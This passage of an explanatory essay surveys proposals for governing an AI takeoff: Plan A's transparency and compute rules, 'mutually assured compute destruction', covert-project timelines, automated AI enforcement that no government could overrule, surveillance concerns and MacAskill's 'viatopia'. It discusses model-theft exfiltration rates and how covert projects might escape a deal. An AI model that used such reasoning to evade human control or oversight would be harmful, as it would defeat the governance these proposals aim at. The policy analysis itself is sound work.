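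This openness would also help cheats. The plan roughly estimates that about 67% of progress in algorithms would leak to covert projects, compared with 14% if researchers worked in sealed facilities. It accepts this because it treats bad decisions by regulators as a greater danger than covert projects. To prevent theft of the models, the plan would limit the data leaving each research site to about a megabyte per second and publish all of it. At that speed, a thief would need decades to extract a model of several hundred terabytes, but only twelve days for a one-terabyte model.

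*Total research transparency would be nice* calls the idea "a very tall order". Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would have to give up much of its lead. Kokotajlo says the plan would carry a roughly 15% risk of total catastrophe even if governments adopted all of it, but he thinks every alternative is worse.

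### What happens if the deal breaks down

Plan A holds back algorithmic progress but lets countries build far more computing power. If the deal collapsed, they could use all of it at once. Davidson's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought, calculates how fast an intelligence explosion could then be. Under the plan, computing power grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

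One proposed arrangement between two rival countries is "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country's new chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the other country. The two countries would also build new data centres where the rival could seize or destroy them without attacking the owner's homeland. For example, the United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada. If the deal failed, both would lose their new data centres and return to roughly the computing power they had at the start.

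Davidson doubts that either country would carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation, which discourages a first attack with nuclear weapons, would here discourage the punishment, because a country that destroyed its rival's data centres would lose its own. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because it would be further behind in the older chips that both countries had kept in storage. In 2040 it would have 20% of the world's computing power and the United States 35%, but China would own 8% of the stored chips and the United States 80%.

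Kokotajlo accepts that a country might get away with breaking the deal if others thought its project was probably safe. He considers that better than the present situation, since everyone would have had years to study the risks. Fear of being conquered is another reason to enforce the deal, but a government with that fear might want to destroy the data centres and be unable to bear the consequences.

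One of Davidson's suggestions is to let highly reliable AI systems destroy data centres automatically if they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but neither government could then overrule the system, which would enforce a single rule. A false alarm could destroy most of the world's economy.

Davidson leans towards a different approach, in which governments ban new data centres and chip factories and let algorithms improve slowly. A country that broke this deal would need time to build more computing power. Kokotajlo finds the proposal reasonable, but points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Extra computing power also allows safer but less efficient methods. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer, but prefers to begin with the ban because it is easier to build data centres later than to persuade people to destroy them.

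Another possibility, called Plan S, is to ban large-scale AI research altogether. Kokotajlo is sympathetic to this but doubts the ban would last. One critic in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement wants to go further and restrict what researchers may publish, because someone might discover how to run superintelligence on modest hardware. Kokotajlo is open to this if there is enough political support, but worries that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks.

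### Disputes and surveillance

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disagreements. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think it is safe and American ones don't, so the two presidents argue and threaten each other until both agree to a ban. The critic doubts that governments would let a rival gain such power over their economies without knowing how they would resolve these disputes. Any tie-breaking rule that suited Washington would probably be unacceptable to Beijing. The kind of takeoff Kokotajlo describes is also harder to recognise than a missile launch, which radar can detect, so experts might still be arguing about whether anyone had broken the agreement when it was too late to respond.

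Defenders of the deal can reply that transparency and the threat of destruction would be an improvement even if governments had to handle each dispute as it arose. That may be true once the deal exists, but it gives governments little reason to sign it.

The critic also fears surveillance, because governments would have physical access to the data centres that run almost all AI, and in the scenario almost everything people do involves AI. The plan allows fully private use on the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and other use on up to 100 billion, so the fully private share could be as small as one-millionth. The plan's defenders reply that it would still work with much more private use, and that surveillance would be worse if a few companies or governments controlled AI in secret. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* also rejects the comparison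 with a "global panopticon". Tracking chips needn't reveal what anyone asks an AI, but the monitoring in Plan A goes well beyond that.

### Slow by nature and slow by agreement

Technical limits, such as a shortage of chips or experiments that take months, may slow a takeoff without anyone having to restrain anyone else. Rivals can compete and copy one another, and even a state that ignores every treaty faces the same limits. Of the kinds of slow takeoff, this one most naturally leaves many powers in place.

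In Plan A, takeoff is slow because governments hold it back. Anyone who stops cooperating can move faster, and the temptation to do so grows as computing power accumulates. The parties therefore have to know what everyone is doing and be able to stop it. If the United States and China could together stop every dangerous project, and neither could escape the agreement, they would have created something close to a singleton. But if either could leave safely, the slowdown would last only as long as both wanted it.

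The plan falls between these cases. Two countries have the power to stop each other, though they might not use it, and Astral Codex Ten describes the rest of the world as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". After the handover in 2040, AIs would have the final say over a few important decisions, as in the limited singleton described earlier. So the length of the takeoff doesn't determine the outcome, and ten years of slow progress could end with many independent powers, a joint authority, or a sudden race with one winner.

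Technical limits can also make an agreement easier to enforce. Kokotajlo points out that if AI progress depends heavily on computing power, a small covert project will be slow. If a small project could reach superintelligence quickly, the largest companies could do so much faster, and the present situation would be even more dangerous. The estimate that ten times the computing power makes an explosion five times faster gives a rough idea of the difference. A covert project with 1.5% of the computing power would take about 19 times as long as one that used all of it:

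| Time to superintelligence with all the computing power | Time with 1.5% of it |
|---|---|
| One year | 19 years |
| Three months | Nearly 5 years |
| One month | 19 months |
| One week | 4 months |

In the first case, governments would have more than a decade to find the project or finish their work on alignment. In the last, they would have to find it almost immediately. An agreed slowdown is therefore most practical if takeoff would have been fairly slow anyway, and hardest to maintain if takeoff would be very fast, when people most need the extra time.

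Governments could begin with a smaller slowdown. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies before it seeks a deal with China. For example, it could require them to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research and training. He guesses this might slow progress by 25–50%. Much Chinese progress depends on copying American work, so he expects China to slow too. The plan would need no world authority, but it would work only as long as Chinese companies couldn't make similar progress on their own.

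### Keeping good futures within reach

In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the philosopher William MacAskill proposes that any such arrangement should aim for "viatopia", an intermediate state of society that is on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares it to a teenager getting a good education before choosing a career. People have often been wrong about the perfect society, so he doesn't want them to choose one now. But he also thinks solving one urgent problem at a time is not enough when superintelligence creates many at once.

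A viatopia would probably have plenty of wealth and knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid war. People would be able to reflect on their values, better arguments would tend to win, and many different futures would remain possible. A limited singleton or a group of cooperating powers might provide these conditions, but permanent tyranny or competition that forced everyone to give up what they valued would not.

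MacAskill more precisely defines a viatopia as a society whose future has at least half the expected value of a guarantee of the best feasible outcome. If extinction counts as zero, a society with a 55% chance of the best feasible outcome and a 45% chance of extinction would qualify, but a perfectly safe society that could never achieve more than 40% of the best outcome's value would not. Anyone who follows Bostrom's rule of avoiding existential disaster might well prefer the safe society, provided its limited prospects didn't themselves count as a disaster.

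One reader objects that "we" have never been able to agree on where to go, so hoping for a useful consensus is itself utopian. MacAskill's proposal requires less agreement than that, because people can agree to keep several options open without agreeing which is best. They would still have to agree on who protects those options. Plan A's long pause could serve as a viatopia if it gave people time to decide. But MacAskill also wants arrangements that nobody can easily overturn, and one new president might be able to end the pause.
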